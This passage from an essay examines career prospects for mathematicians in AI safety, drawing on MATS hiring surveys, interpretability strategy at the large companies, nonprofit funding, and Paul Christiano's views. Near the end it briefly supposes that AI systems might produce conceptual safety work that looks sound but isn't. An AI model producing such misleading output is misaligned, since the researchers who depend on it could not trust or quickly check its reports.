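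This was partly because a Connector usually starts a small organisation to pursue their own idea, and then needs other people to work on it. Hiring a second Connector might mean paying for a rival idea. Funders of independent researchers also wanted more proposals on a few promising subjects instead of many speculative new ones. Academic laboratories valued Connectors more than companies or small nonprofits did, but they too mainly wanted Iterators.

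None of this translates exactly into demand for theorists. Yams and colleagues counted Christiano as a Connector, but noted that most Connectors can also design and run experiments. The theorist Timaeus advertised for would extend a theory that others had already built. That person would be closer to an Iterator who works with proofs, a type the MATS scheme does not name. The 2024 study therefore shows weak demand for people with new agendas, but provides little evidence about demand at the few organisations that already have a mathematical agenda and need help with it.

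In the last quarter of 2025, MATS did another 23 interviews, this time with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Employers still strongly preferred Iterators. But a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the everyday work of running experiments. Employers also expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years.

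This is evidence of what employers expected, which is weaker than evidence of what they will do. The report on the second study is, by its own description, a synthesis of impressions. A reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, and worried about what would happen to people who prepared for Connector jobs that never appeared. The author replied that MATS had not formally checked, but he thought the large companies now wanted a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with very good judgement about what to study.

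More demand for Connectors would not necessarily help beginners either. The interviewees' main complaint was a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors, which led organisations to hire only those who could already work alone. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, published by 80,000 Hours in January 2026, also listed research managers, founders and experienced professionals among the people the field lacked. Much of that article came from a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, so it is not independent support. But it suggests that a mathematician who has supervised doctoral students for years could suit jobs that a new graduate would struggle to get.

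### Will theorists' jobs last?

Pragmatic interpretability may need less theory, which would hurt theorists' prospects. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved towards work that has practical uses sooner, and neither asks for mathematics in its interpretability job postings. A probe that detects requests for help with hacking can work well without a theorem explaining why. These companies are likely to hire fewer people for purely theoretical work, but they employed few to begin with. The change probably matters more for mathematicians who hoped to trace circuits there.

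Large companies have shifted away from theory, but nonprofits have mostly moved toward it. Principles of Intelligence was recruiting for ambitious interpretability a few months after Google DeepMind's team explained why it had given up on complete reverse-engineering. Resolution received its grant a few months after that. Christiano thinks the safety community undervalues theoretical work, which is part of his reason for returning to ARC. Nonprofits are still funding and hiring theorists, so the shift at large companies has not ended demand for theory. It may have left theorists more dependent on philanthropists who disagree with the companies.

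Automation gives theorists more reason for hope. As AI agents make experiments easier to run, choosing the right ones matters more, and a good theory can help researchers choose. Timaeus reports that its AI research assistants already produce theoretical calculations, run experiments and write code, and that its researchers' main difficulty is now checking and directing the work. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its residency, saying that framing a research agenda matters more as models improve. This argument is better supported than the forecasts in the MATS interviews, because Timaeus is describing how its own staff work and Anthropic is offering to pay people for this ability.

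The hiring favours experienced people, though. Timaeus says that directing AI assistants is much like supervising graduate students, and that applicants who have done either will stand out. Anthropic's residents must already have led ambitious technical work. New mathematics PhDs have usually spent years learning to carry out someone else's research programme, and AI is taking over that part of research fastest.

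AI systems now also prove major theorems, so the ability to find a proof may become less scarce. Employers have begun to adapt. Timaeus would particularly like its theorists to know Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and tools that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. Christiano wants to hire someone to automate research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as quickly as possible, but ARC's hiring page only invites expressions of interest from automation engineers and gives no date. No figures show that any employer has yet hired fewer theorists because of this. The expectation that employers will do so is an inference, though a fairly strong one for theorists whose main strength is technique.

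In much of the mathematics of interpretability, the main problem is still working out what to prove. A mathematician working on a famous conjecture already knows that, but ARC has spent years trying to define what would count as an explanation of a neural network. A computer can check whether a theorem follows from a definition, but not whether the definition captures what a safety team needs to know. ARC prefers MATS fellows who can do productive research without a formal statement of the problem. People with that ability should stay valuable for longer. They might even benefit if proofs become easier to produce, because they could test more definitions in the same time.

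Christiano argues against funders waiting in the expectation that better AI systems will soon do the conceptual work too. If current safety methods fail, he expects people to have months or years to find new ones, with emergencies taking up most of their attention. AI systems might produce conceptual work that looks good but isn't, and people might not be able to judge it quickly in an unfamiliar subject. Work done in advance would then be valuable even if AI eventually did most of the research.

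However, Christiano does not expect people to solve the whole problem themselves. According to the summary of his views in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligent AI under control, and he hopes AI systems will find the answer while they rapidly improve one another. On this view, theorists are needed most in the next few years, to prepare ideas that AI systems can build on. That gives donors a good reason to pay theorists now, but not to promise them jobs in 2035.
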